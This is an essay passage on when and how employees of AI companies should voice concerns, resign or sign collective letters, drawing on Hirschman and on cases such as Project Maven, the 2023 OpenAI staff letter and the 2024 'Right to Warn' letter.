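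Hirschman also saw that some organisations produce harms that people can't escape by leaving. A customer who dislikes a baker's bread can change bakers, but someone who resigns from an AI company can still be affected by its models. This gives her a reason to keep speaking out after she leaves. It can also lead her to stay too long, because the worse the company becomes, the more she may feel she has to stay to prevent something even worse. She can test this by asking what her presence has prevented in the past year. If she can't think of anything, she should doubt that staying another year will prevent more.

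### What staff have done together

On Dietz's principle, an employee may have no group-based reason to join a protest that nobody else will join, but she gains one if enough colleagues will act once she does. Employees can arrange this by privately collecting signatures for a letter and publishing it only if, say, 200 people sign. The payments engineer can sign as easily as anyone else, even though she has no part in holding the model back.

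Staff letters have sometimes worked. In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a letter against the company's work on Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the US military, and some resigned. Google let the contract lapse and published principles that ruled out using its AI for weapons. But the company could still revise those principles, and in February 2025 it removed the weapons pledge.

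The most powerful staff letter in the industry was meant instead to reverse the OpenAI board's dismissal of its chief executive, Sam Altman. In November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated him. He returned within days. As Hirschman would have expected, voice was effective when backed by a credible threat of exit. But the staff also defeated a board whose job was to put the company's mission before profit, so we can't assume that staff will always use their power to strengthen a company's checks on itself.

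In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked AI companies to do four things:

- stop using agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risks;
- create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation;
- support a culture of open criticism;
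- not retaliate against staff who share risk-related confidential information publicly after other processes have failed.

OpenAI had already conceded the first request. A few weeks earlier, Vox had reported that departing staff could lose equity they had earned if they didn't sign an agreement not to criticise the company, and OpenAI then said it would not enforce these terms. SB 53 has since met part of the second request by requiring an anonymous internal reporting channel, but Californian staff still lack explicit protection for what the fourth request covers.

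Two researchers resigned publicly in February 2026. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI and wrote in the *New York Times* that she objected to its approach to advertising in ChatGPT. She also suggested other ways to pay for the service. Mrinank Sharma, who had led safeguards research at Anthropic, published a letter about how hard it is to let one's values govern one's actions, but didn't accuse the company of breaking a particular commitment. Both were entitled to leave for their own reasons, but specific complaints like Hitzig's are more useful for changing a company, because managers can answer them and colleagues can check the answers.

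The "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026, about the pace at which companies develop the most advanced AI, had over 1,100 signatories at its launch, compared with thirteen for the letter of 2024. AI companies endorsed it. Their endorsement makes it safer for staff to sign, but it isn't a promise to do anything by a particular date. The signatories could ask each company what it will do, by when, and who will be in charge, so that they can tell if it doesn't happen.
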